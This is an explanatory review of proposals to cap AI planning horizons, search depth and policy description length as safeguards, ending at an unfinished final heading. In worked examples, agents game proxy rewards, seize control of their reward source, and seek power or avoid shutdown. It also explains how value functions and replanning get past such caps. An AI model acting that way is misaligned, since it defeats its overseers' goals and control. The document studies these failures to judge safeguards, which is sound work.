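# Limits on plan length and description complexity as a safeguard against dangerous optimization

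## Which limits are proposed and what they would have to achieve

An optimizer is a system that selects actions or plans because they score highly on a goal. Examples include a route planner that picks the fastest road and a software agent that keeps changing a program until it passes its tests. Optimizers can do harm when the score leaves out something people care about, and a more thorough search may only find more ways to raise the score. Much safety research tries to improve the goal or the supervision. A smaller body of work leaves the goal as it is and puts a cap on how far ahead the optimizer may plan, how deeply it may search, how many actions it may take before a person steps in, or how long a description of its behaviour may be.

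Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and to take a long time. They therefore suggest, among other precautions, ensuring that a system can plan only over a short horizon. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, go further and would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that an agent that maximizes a reward which people might one day withhold has a strong incentive to take control away from those people, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in advance.

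Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes capping the number of actions an agent may take in sequence. Designers can remove plainly dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from those available to the agent. Each remaining action is then harmless in normal circumstances, and a few in a row are nearly as safe. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe.

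The intuition covers only part of what can go wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, agree that misalignment is easier to identify and address in a system without a long-horizon goal. Their easier cases include a chatbot that echoes its user's opinions, and their harder ones include a city-planning system that fabricates polls to get its design adopted. But they also describe a class of accident, "mistakes", in which a short sequence of outputs causes harm directly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. They leave mistakes aside because they expect testing and other standard engineering practice to deal with them, not because they think short sequences are safe.

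### A cleaning robot and its reward

An example adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduces the terms. A robot works a night of 46 steps in an office with two messes on the floor and a full bin. Clearing a mess takes three steps: drive to it, pick it up, and drop it in the bin. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation the robot can meet. A plan is one sequence of actions. The robot receives a number called a reward after each step, and its goal is a high total.

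Suppose designers want a robot to keep an office tidy. Their true reward is one point for every step that ends with all the rubbish in the bin, but they have no good way to measure that. They instead install a proxy reward, the score the robot actually optimizes, which gives one point each time rubbish drops into the bin.

The intended policy clears both messes in six steps and then stands still. It earns 2 points on the proxy reward and 41 on the true one. Another policy clears both messes, then ten times before morning tips the bin so that one mess falls out and clears it again. It earns 12 points on the proxy reward and 11 on the true one. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy reward by means the designers did not want.

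*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an exact threshold for reward hacking. It occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, the familiar or trusted policy used for comparison. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J is the total a policy π earns and R is the true reward. With honest cleaning as the base policy, the proxy-optimized policy counts as reward hacking because it earns 11 and honest cleaning earns 41.

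The proxy and the true reward can differ in ordinary ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats a proxy as hackable when it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order to the true reward. If the true reward is 1 for a clean attic, 1.5 for a clean bedroom and 3 for a clean kitchen, then a proxy is hackable if it ranks a clean attic and bedroom together (a true reward of 2.5) above a clean kitchen alone.

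A value function estimates the total future reward obtainable from a situation, so the robot can judge a position without simulating the rest of the night. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a point arriving k steps from now counts as γ^k. The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that still matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon count for less but never drop to zero. At γ = 0.5 the horizon is only 2 steps, but the robot still does better by tipping the bin than by standing still, because the point arrives three steps after the tip and counts as 0.125, while standing still yields nothing.

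### Five things that can be short

A proposal to keep an optimizer "short-sighted" or "simple" could refer to any of five quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | What a cap would do to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steps executed | Actions the system takes before it stops or a person steps in | Halt it after a set number of actions |
| Planning horizon | Future steps that count when the system chooses its next action | Ignore every point beyond that step |
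| Search depth | Steps the system explicitly simulates before it estimates the rest | Cut the simulation off at that depth |
| Training horizon | How far forward the consequences of an action can affect the reward that trains it | Credit each action with its next few steps only |
| Description length | Bits in the shortest program that produces the policy (its Kolmogorov complexity, K) | Admit only policies below a set number of bits |

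With one exception, each of these can be short while the others are long.

The number of steps executed may not reflect how much optimization produced them. Suppose the designers change the proxy reward to one point for every step in which the camera registers no mess. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot with that reward "might simply close its eyes". It shuts the lens cover on the first step and collects 46 points, while honest cleaning collects 41. That single action may depend on a comparison of every alternative over the whole night, a simulation of all 46 steps, training on thousands of complete nights and a network of billions of numbers. The count also depends on what qualifies as a step. Osogami notes that a regulator could count every action or only those with a tangible effect outside the system, such as calls to other software, and leave out the individual word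 fragments that a language model generates while it reasons.

A short planning horizon does not limit how many steps a robot executes, since a robot that plans three steps ahead can still run every night for years. We also can't infer much about training from a short horizon. Suppose the developers try out many robots, again giving a point for each mess in the bin, and keep those with the highest totals for a whole night. This selection can produce a robot that tips the bin by reflex when the floor is clear, even if it weighs no future steps. However, a short planning horizon does limit search depth, because there is no use in simulating steps that will not count.

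The converse fails because of the value function. Suppose the robot simulates one step and looks up the value of the resulting situation. With γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, a night that never ends, a clear floor is worth about 2.12 points to a robot that will keep tipping the bin, and a floor with a fresh spill is worth about 2.36. Discounted by one step, tipping is worth 2.12 and standing still 1.91, so a one-step search picks the hack. The value function already includes rewards from later steps, and limiting the search depth does not remove them.

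A system trained over a short horizon can still plan far ahead. For example, if a robot's training adjusts only how firmly its gripper closes, one grip at a time, the training horizon is a single step. The same robot may also have a separately written planner that plans the whole night's work.

Description length is the limit least related to the others. "Try every sequence of 46 actions and carry out the one with the most points" is a very short program, but with six actions to choose from, it would have to examine about 6 × 10^35 sequences. A table that lists an action for every possible camera image involves no planning ahead, yet for a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels it has about 10^30 entries, and no short program can replace it unless those entries follow some pattern.

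### Reliable and useful

A cap on plan length or description complexity has to be reliable, meaning that no harmful policy fits under it, and useful, meaning that the policies people want still fit.

The earlier example of a robot rewarded for messes dropped in the bin shows how a cap on the planning horizon would work. The example assumes that the robot stands still when no plan within its horizon earns a point, and that it takes the earlier point when totals tie. With a horizon of two steps, it never moves, because clearing a mess takes three. With three steps, it clears both messes and stops, because tipping the bin and clearing the spill takes four. With four steps, it starts tipping the bin. A cap of exactly three steps passes both tests, but the designers can find that number only if they know the honest task and the hack in advance.

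Even this fails if the example changes slightly. If the spilled mess lands beside the robot, so that clearing it takes two steps, the hack takes three steps, the same as honest cleaning, and no planning horizon separates them. With the camera reward, closing the lens cover earns reward on the first step, so the hack works at every horizon, and shortening the horizon only removes the robot's incentive to clean.

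The argument for caps thus depends on whether harmful policies need more steps, or more bits, than wanted ones. Osogami acknowledges that longer sequences widen the set of outcomes an agent can achieve, and that "usefulness and risk often scale together". Recent reviews report a similar tension. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a large toolkit for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of AI systems, but adds that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes planners that repeatedly replan over a limited window and work under explicit limits on tool calls or cost. These planners are typically more predictable, but less autonomous, and their results are somewhat worse.

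### From bounded rationality to limited optimization

The idea of a chooser with limited search goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed a person who could rank every outcome and compute the best option. Simon replaced this with choice by what his 1953 draft called organisms of limited computational ability. In his example, a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable takes the first offer that reaches it, and raises the acceptable price if good offers come easily. Simon also experimented with two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a good move instead of the best one. He described a player who looks ahead to some horizon and estimates how good the position is there, which combines a search depth with a value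 function. Simon presents these limits as facts about organisms, not as a safeguard, and his chess figures suggest how much a chooser can reduce its search and still find a good move.

Seventy years later, Shah and colleagues assessed such limits as safeguards under the name "limited optimization". They use the term for agent designs that prevent reward hacking even when nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training, and they divide these designs into three kinds.

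Some designs limit how much an agent optimizes, on the intuition that finding a hack takes more optimization than finding the desired behaviour. A satisficer takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold, much like Simon's house seller. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of actions. Shah and colleagues do not expect limiting optimization to be a cost-effective safeguard, because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". For example, with a threshold of two points, the robot can stop after two messes, which is fine tonight but leaves three on the floor on a night with five. If the threshold is raised to three, the robot can reach it tonight only by tipping the bin. Shah and colleagues cite no measurement for their judgement about cost-effectiveness.

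Designs that limit certainty train the agent as if an adversary had chosen its environment, so that it does not rely too heavily on one set of assumptions about that environment. In their pure form, these designs also have significant drawbacks, though Shah and colleagues think large improvements are possible.

They are more favorable to what they call a limited planning horizon. The label is a little misleading because their method, myopic training, limits the training horizon, so no update to the agent depends on outcomes beyond a set number of steps. Their example is a coding agent that writes both the tests and the code. If training rewards the two together, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to exploit. If training treats them separately, writing a test earns no credit when the code later passes it easily. In the robot's case, a three-step training horizon would never give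 tipping the bin credit for the point that arrives on the fourth step.

Unlike the other methods, they say, myopic training leaves performance over short stretches alone and gives up only optimization over long ones. That is still a real loss, and they warn that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. To address this, they propose adding a trusted overseer's approval of each step to the reward, but they concede that a very powerful agent could exploit the approval as well. They also wrote that most of these methods, with the one notable exception of myopic training with approval, had never been tried in frontier AI systems.

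## What theory says about short planning horizons

For the cleaning robot, the longest safe planning horizon depended on how many steps the hack took. A simpler example shows this dependence exactly. In it, a system plans to take control away from people, which is the kind of plan Bengio and colleagues worry about.

An agent earns 1 point per step for ordinary work. At any moment it can instead spend 3 steps seizing control of whatever hands out its reward. Those 3 steps earn nothing, and afterwards the agent earns 2 points per step for ever.

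Suppose the agent discounts by a factor γ per step. Ordinary work is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ). Seizing control is worth 2γ³/(1−γ), because the agent receives twice the reward per step, starting three steps later. Seizing control is therefore worth more than ordinary work when γ³ exceeds 1/2. This happens when γ is above 0.794, which corresponds to a discount horizon of more than about 4.8 steps.

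Now suppose the agent uses plain lookahead, which adds up the rewards from the next N steps at full weight and ignores everything after them. Ordinary work earns N points and seizing control earns 2(N−3). The two tie at N = 6, and seizing control earns more when N is 7 or greater.

A 5-step horizon therefore leads to different behavior under the two schemes. With a plain lookahead of 5, the agent keeps working. With γ = 0.8, the discount horizon is also 5, but the agent seizes control because 2 × 0.8³ = 1.024, which is just above 1. The small later gains continue indefinitely, and together they are just enough to make seizing control worth more than working. A rule that limits planning horizons would have to specify which kind of horizon it limits.

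More generally, if seizing control takes k steps and multiplies the reward by m, an agent with discount factor γ gains from it when γ^k exceeds 1/m, and an agent with a fixed horizon of N steps gains when N exceeds km/(m−1).

| Steps needed to seize control | Reward per step afterwards | Pays at a discount horizon above | Pays at a plain lookahead above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 43.8 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.8 | 6 |
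| 3 | 10 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The environment determines the numbers in the first two columns, and the designer may not know them. They can also change while the agent is running. If somebody installs a tool that does all three steps at once, an agent with a horizon of 4 becomes unsafe even though its horizon hasn't changed.

The change is also abrupt. Every environment with finitely many situations and actions has a threshold for γ above which the best policy stops changing. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses the term "Blackwell discount factor" for this threshold. In the example it is 0.794, so an agent with γ = 0.8 behaves the same as one with γ = 0.999. A designer who slightly overshoots the safe value therefore gets the same behaviour as one who sets no cap.

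This arithmetic also doesn't depend on whether the agent seizes control. It is the same if the agent spends the 3 unrewarded steps repairing a machine that then doubles its output, so any horizon that rules out the seizure also rules out the repair.

How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon also depends on the environment. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari bound this loss for an agent with an accurate model, using properties of the rewards and of how situations follow one another. One such property, which Lefebvre and Durand also use, is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of what comes next. If actions don't change these probabilities, an agent that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose present suggestions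 do not affect the outcome of later ones. But an agent in such an environment has no way to seize control, so the guarantee that a cap on planning sacrifices little performance is strongest where the cap has the least to prevent.

### One-step search with a value function

These thresholds assume that the agent ignores everything beyond its lookahead. They don't apply if it also has a value function, which is why the cleaning robot tipped the bin after a one-step search.

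The reason lies in the Bellman equation, which defines the best obtainable value V* of a situation s in terms of the situation s′ that follows it:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ V*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and if the outcome is uncertain, V*(s′) stands for the average value over the possible next situations. V*(s′) is the best sum of the next reward and the value of the situation after that, which is defined the same way. It therefore includes the best total reward for the whole future. An agent that looks one step ahead and adds V*(s′) to each action's immediate reward makes the same choice as an agent that compares complete futures.

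In the seize-control example with γ = 0.9, having control is worth 2/(1−0.9) = 20 points, being one step away is worth 18, and being two steps away is worth 16.2. The starting position is worth 14.58. Using these values as estimates, a one-step search compares another step of ordinary work, 1 + 0.9 × 14.58 = 14.12, with a first step towards control, 0 + 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.58. It picks the step towards control, even though that step earns no points. If the value estimates are replaced with zeros, the comparison is 1 against 0 and the agent keeps working.

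*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) defines value recursively for an agent that looks n steps ahead. The value with no steps left is zero, and each longer lookahead builds on the one before. Holtman uses this cutoff so that the computation finishes in finite time, but the final zero also limits the planning horizon, because the agent ignores any reward after step n. If a designer keeps the n steps but replaces the zero with a learned estimate of later value, the search depth is still capped but the planning horizon is not.

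In the example, the one-step search still picks control with imperfect estimates, as long as each is within 0.25 points of the true value, an error of less than 2 percent. The horizon over which the value function was computed matters more. At γ = 0.7, the starting position is worth 3.33 and being two steps short of control is worth 3.27, so a one-step search that uses these values stays with ordinary work. A cap meant to limit planning therefore has to apply to the value function too.

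Engineers deliberately add value estimates to short searches. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that takes over when a learned policy is about to do something unsafe, such as steering into an obstacle. The planner searches n steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of later reward, multiplied by γ^n. In the paper's example, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planner's horizon, but there is a puddle beyond the horizon on the right. The planner goes left because the estimate reflects the puddle. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost during these takeovers falls exponentially as the search gets deeper.

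Their system's safety guarantee comes from a separate backup policy, not from the short search. The planner may only pass through situations from which the backup policy can still bring the system to a safe state, and the software checks this by simulation. Neural networks that play strong chess without any search are a more extreme example of a value estimate, or a policy learned from one, replacing lookahead.

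### Planning again at every step

A planner that assigns zero value to everything after its horizon does not stop acting when it reaches that horizon. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a "short time horizon agent" that plans N steps ahead but acts for an unlimited number of steps. At each step, it builds a model of the world that starts from the present situation and ends N steps later, finds the best policy within that model, and carries out the first action. It then repeats the process from the new situation.

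Holtman claims three benefits for this design. The agent never starts a plan to build new capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps, so overseers can more easily interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Designers can more easily write a reward function that is safe enough, because a mistaken view of events in the far future has no immediate consequences. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

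Holtman lists these benefits without proving them, and the claim about long-term plans is weaker than it looks. An agent that replans can complete an investment much longer than N steps if each stage produces a net gain within N steps. Suppose an agent plans 3 steps ahead and earns 1 point for each step it works. It can instead use a step to double its earnings per step of work, up to ten times. Working for all 3 steps earns 3 points, while doubling first and then working earns 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, so it doubles. On the next step, doubling again would earn 8 points and working would earn 6, so it doubles again. It earns nothing for ten steps and then earns 1,024 points per step. Every 3-step plan included some work, but the agent replanned at each step and postponed the work until it had no doublings left.

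Replanning also matters when an agent is partway along a route that it would not have started. Suppose the agent in the original example has a plain lookahead of 5 steps and can go back to work at any time. At the starting position, it chooses to work. After one step towards control, finishing the route earns 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points and going back earns 5, so it finishes. Many learning agents occasionally take a random action to explore, and one such step towards control would be enough to make this agent continue. To make the agent turn back from every point on the route, the designer has to cut the lookahead from 6 steps to 2.

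An agent that plans only N steps ahead seems easier for people to beat in a fight, but a criminal could exploit the same weakness by offering it a deal whose downside comes at step N + 1.

In the same paper, Holtman supplements the short horizon with a stop button, an automatic stop after a set number of steps, and another automatic stop when the agent's own projected total gets too high. At γ = 0.9, ordinary work is worth 10 points and seizing control 14.58, so a limit of 12 would halt the agent before its first step towards control. To choose that limit, the designer again has to know roughly what both courses of action are worth. Holtman argues that no technology can provably remove all the remaining risk, and recommends several redundant mechanisms and layers of oversight for any potentially powerful agent.

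### Power-seeking and the discount factor

In the example, seizing control pays because of one particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper whose published version dates from 2021, ask what the best policy looks like for most rewards an agent might have. They define the power of a situation as the average, over many reward functions, of the best total the agent can obtain from there. They leave out the reward for the situation itself, and rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

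POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The definition of power includes the discount factor γ. In one of the paper's illustrations, each situation carries a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays for ever, has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A situation from which the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbour and remain there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but has to come straight back, the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from about 0.67 when the agent considers only the next step to 0.58 as γ approaches 1. Having to leave the neighbour therefore barely reduces the power of a short-sighted agent.

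Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions, and that these symmetries exist in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down. Their results depend to different degrees on the discount factor γ. In their example, the situation with more options has at least as much power as the one with fewer for every γ from 0 to 1 and for most distributions of reward. Their proof that agents tend to steer towards larger sets of final outcomes, by contrast, applies to agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case in which distant steps count as much as near ones. When γ = 0 and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, they find no preference between a branch with more options and one with fewer, because only the next reward matters.

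A small example shows how the incentive to avoid shutdown changes between these extremes. An agent can either be shut down, which is a single final state, or enter a corridor that leads to any one of nine other final states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The corridor is the better choice for a fraction 0.5 + 0.4γ of reward functions, which is 50 percent at γ = 0, 70 percent at γ = 0.5 (a discount horizon of only 2 steps), and close to 90 percent as γ approaches 1. Shortening the horizon therefore weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown but removes it only at γ = 0.

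*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that extends this work, suggests that a short horizon may change which kind of power an agent pursues. Optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power when γ is low and long-term power when γ is close to 1. The thesis also shows that at γ = 1, an agent that is able to stay where it is can't gain power by moving, because its present power already includes everything it could reach later. Such an agent can still lose power, but it has no need to hurry to collect it, whereas for an impatient agent it matters how close a source of power is.

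These theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work. The theorems also describe most reward functions, so they may not hold for the one a developer chooses. They give reasons to expect less long-term power-seeking from short-sighted agents, but they do not identify a horizon below which it stops.

### Planning with a poor model

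Engineers also have a reason unrelated to power for shortening planning horizons. An agent usually has to plan with a model of the world estimated from limited data, and the further ahead it plans, the more the model's errors affect its plans.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model as a form of overfitting, in which a learner fits the accidents of its data. They fix the reward, consider every possible way the world could work, and count the policies that are optimal in at least one of these worlds. When the discount factor γ is 0, there is only one such policy (unless two actions tie), which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation. As γ rises, the set gains policies and loses none. For some γ below 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the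 |A|^|S| possible policies, where |S| is the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. With 10 situations and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024. A planner with a short horizon therefore has fewer policies to choose from and fewer ways to fit errors in its model.

Their proof that no policy leaves the set works by adding delays to the world. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 in a world that has an 8/9 chance of not changing at each step ranks all policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 does in the same world without delays. A horizon of a fixed number of steps is therefore effectively longer when more can happen in each step.

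Jiang and colleagues also bound the total reward that an agent loses by planning with discount factor γ and an estimated model, when people judge it by a longer-sighted factor γ_eval. With probability at least 1−p, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) × R_max + 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π|/p) / 2n )

R_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of observations of each action in each situation, and |Π| is the size of the policy set just described. The first term bounds the loss from short-sightedness, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second bounds the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is usually intermediate. The bound is loose. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss of up to 90 points out of a possible 100.

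The experiments support the pattern better than the bound does. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 situations and 2 actions, and judged every policy at γ_eval = 0.99. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. On average, the best γ for planning was always well below 0.99, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern with a tree-search planner on the RockSample benchmark, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

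This gives developers a practical reason to keep horizons short, but the reason weakens as their systems improve. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) study an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries what it learns about the world from one to the next. The best planning horizon lengthens as the agent gains experience, and they propose rules for gradually raising the discount factor. A developer who follows such rules relaxes the cap on the horizon as the agent's knowledge of the world becomes more accurate.

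A small set of policies is not necessarily safe, either. Jiang and colleagues note that their count assumes a fixed, known reward, and that if the reward could vary, every policy could be optimal at every γ. When the reward is wrong, the only policy left at γ = 0 is the one that collects the most proxy reward immediately, which for the robot with the camera reward means shutting the lens cover.

### The safe-horizon theorem

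*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives an exact safety condition from the link between model error and planning horizon. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world, since an agent planning with that model can then prefer the worse policy. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random mixtures of actions, then any two models that rank policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models rates all policies the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

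The paper therefore asks for less, and tolerates reversals up to a size ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies exists for which the real world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and ε is measured in total discounted reward. The model's error δ is the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the real world assign to what happens next. With δ = 0.01, no prediction about the next step is off by more than one percentage point. The theorem then defines the safe horizon as

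H(ε, δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

and guarantees that no reversal larger than ε exists, on any set of policies, as long as the discount horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H.

The proof uses an earlier result by Lobel and Parr, which shows that the model's error in the value of any one policy is at most B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ), where h is the discount horizon. For a reversal, the model's estimate has to be too high for one policy and too low for another, and the two errors together have to exceed 2ε. Neither error can exceed B, so no such reversal is possible if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

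The table gives H for two levels of tolerance.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 |

The safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of ε/δ, so planning ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. At δ = 0.01, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows fewer than 4 steps.

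The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the paper gives a case that reaches the limit. In this case, one situation pays 1 point per step and another pays nothing and has no exit. In the first situation, one action is safe and the other leads to the dead end with probability δ. The model swaps the two actions, so an agent that relies on it takes the risky one. With δ = 0.01 and a discount horizon of 100, the agent loses 49.7 of a possible 100 points, although the model's next-step probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point.

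Most models will do better than this worst case. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in small examples at γ = 0.9, where the total can't exceed 10 points. For two very inaccurate models, the theorem allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest actual ones are 0.66 and 4.35. The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of situations and actions. To apply it, a developer needs to know δ for every situation, including those the agent has never encountered.

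Severe accidents also shorten the safe horizon, because they widen the range of rewards. Suppose a good step earns 1 point, a disaster loses 999, and the designers will not accept a reversal worth more than 0.1 points. Rescaling this 1,000-point range to the interval from 0 to 1 makes their tolerance ε = 0.0001. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 1.01 steps. Even with δ = 0.001 it is only 1.09, so the agent can hardly plan at all.

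### Wrong rewards at short horizons

The theorem compares two models of the world under the same reward, which it assumes is correct. At γ = 0, an error in the model can't do any harm because the agent never uses the model's predictions, but an error in the reward still can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the parallel result for rewards, first proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. On the same large sets of policies, any two rewards that rank policies differently will put some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the rewards rates every policy the same. This holds at every discount factor, including zero.

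The paper's example has two actions, one of which yields the true reward and the other the proxy reward. An agent that optimizes the proxy takes the wrong action on every step, whatever its horizon. A perfect model of the world would not help, because neither reward depends on the actions' later effects. The paper also shows that every case of a misleading world model can be recast as a case of a misleading reward, but not the other way around.

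In the seize-control example, the agent's model is correct but its reward is faulty, because it gives double for something nobody wanted. Halving the rewards brings them into the theorem's range without changing any threshold. With ε = 0.1, the safe horizon passes 4.8 steps once δ falls below about 0.0055. Below that value, a designer who extends the agent's horizon as far as the theorem allows will have an agent that seizes control after predicting the consequences almost perfectly.

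## What theory says about short descriptions

A cap on description length limits how complex a policy can be, however far ahead the policy looks. It is meant to rule out policies that could outmanoeuvre people, on the assumption that any such policy would be complex. The cleaning robot example casts doubt on this assumption, because "close the lens cover and stop" is a shorter instruction than any that gets two messes into a bin. More generally, the best policy for a goal never takes much longer to describe than the goal and the environment do.

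### The best policy as a short program

Suppose an agent acts for a finite number of steps in an environment E with a reward R. A program could list every possible policy, use a description of E to work out the average total reward of each, and print the policy with the highest total. Such a program consists of a description of E, a description of R, and instructions for listing and comparing. The instructions are the same for every environment and goal, so their length is a constant, c. An optimal policy π* therefore satisfies

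K(π*) ≤ K(E) + K(R) + c

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, rely on a more general version of this point. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into policies, and argue that describing the resulting policy takes little more than the combined length of the two. Exhaustive search is a planner with a very short description. Michael Cohen and others use the same fact to argue against a different safeguard, a limit on how far a policy may depart from a trusted one.

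In chess, E is the rules, R is a point for a win, and the search follows every line of play to the end of the game. A program that does this fits in a few thousand bytes and would play perfectly if it ever finished. A lookup table with the best move for every position would play just as well, but it would need around 10^44 entries, one for each legal position. The program and the table describe the same policy, and K measures only the length of the shortest description. A cap of 100,000 bits would therefore allow perfect chess. It would exclude today's large language models, which store billions of numbers, unless somebody found a far shorter program that behaves identically.

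The bound applies equally to goals that nobody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reversing the sign of a reward takes only a short instruction. If a program that searches for the cleanest office fits under a cap with a few bits to spare, one that searches for the dirtiest office also fits. A careless goal can also be shorter than a careful one. For example, "no mess in the camera image" is shorter than a goal that also protects the furniture and the lens.

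A rule that capped K would also have to name a programming language. The choice changes K by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large, because somebody could design a language that writes one chosen planner and reward as a single "0". K also can't be computed in general. A developer can prove that a policy has a short description by producing a short program for it, but no general method can find the shortest program.

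The bound is still worrying for an agent in the real world. A full description of the world is very long, but the agent doesn't have to contain one from the start, because it can begin as a short learning program and learn the rest by observation.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s of complexity up to n must itself be roughly n bits long. For any predictor, another program can run it and always output the opposite of the symbol it predicts. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor of n bits gets every symbol wrong on some sequence with a description of about n bits. The result also holds for complexity measures that include running time, because flipping a symbol takes almost no time.

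A cap on description length therefore limits how general a system can be. However, the theorem guarantees failure on at least one sequence, which may have nothing to do with any harm people want to prevent. Legg also shows that a very short predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as any long random string repeated forever.

### Charging for running time

Exhaustive chess search is short but would never finish in practice, so a natural repair is to charge for time as well. A measure named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

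Kt(x) = minimum over programs p that produce x of [ length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p) ]

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the total. Writing out one plan for the robot, with 46 actions and six choices at each step, takes 46 × log₂ 6, or about 119 bits. Searching through all 6^46 plans takes a short program, plus running time that adds 119 bits for the number of plans and about 6 more for simulating the 46 steps of each. For a single plan, searching and storing therefore take nearly the same number of bits. But if the robot works in 1,000 different offices, storing the plans takes 119,000 bits, while the search program stays the same length. The bits added for its running time also stay the same, as long as time is counted separately for each plan.

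Levin's measure therefore does little to deter search. A chess program could work backwards from finished games through all 10^44 or so positions. At 100 steps of computation per position, this would take 10^46 steps, which no computer could carry out. Yet the measure would add only about 153 bits for those steps to the length of a program that already takes up several thousand bytes.

A tight time limit restricts blind search. Each further action adds 2.6 bits to the search time, so a limit of 50 bits, or about 10^15 steps, covers sequences of at most 19 actions. Better algorithms avoid this restriction. If the office has a million possible situations, a program can apply the Bellman equation backwards from the morning, which takes about 10^6 × 6 × 46 calculations, or 28 bits. Planning for two nights instead of one adds one more bit.

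Limiting time directly, for example to one second per decision, is much stricter. It rules out playing chess by exhaustive search, but a program could still play well because the limit doesn't apply to the months developers can spend computing a value function beforehand. A value function stored in a large neural network takes many bits, so a designer could make both approaches harder by limiting length and time together. Policies that are both short and quick would still be allowed, such as closing the lens cover, which is one instruction that takes one step.

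### Why compact policies may contain a search

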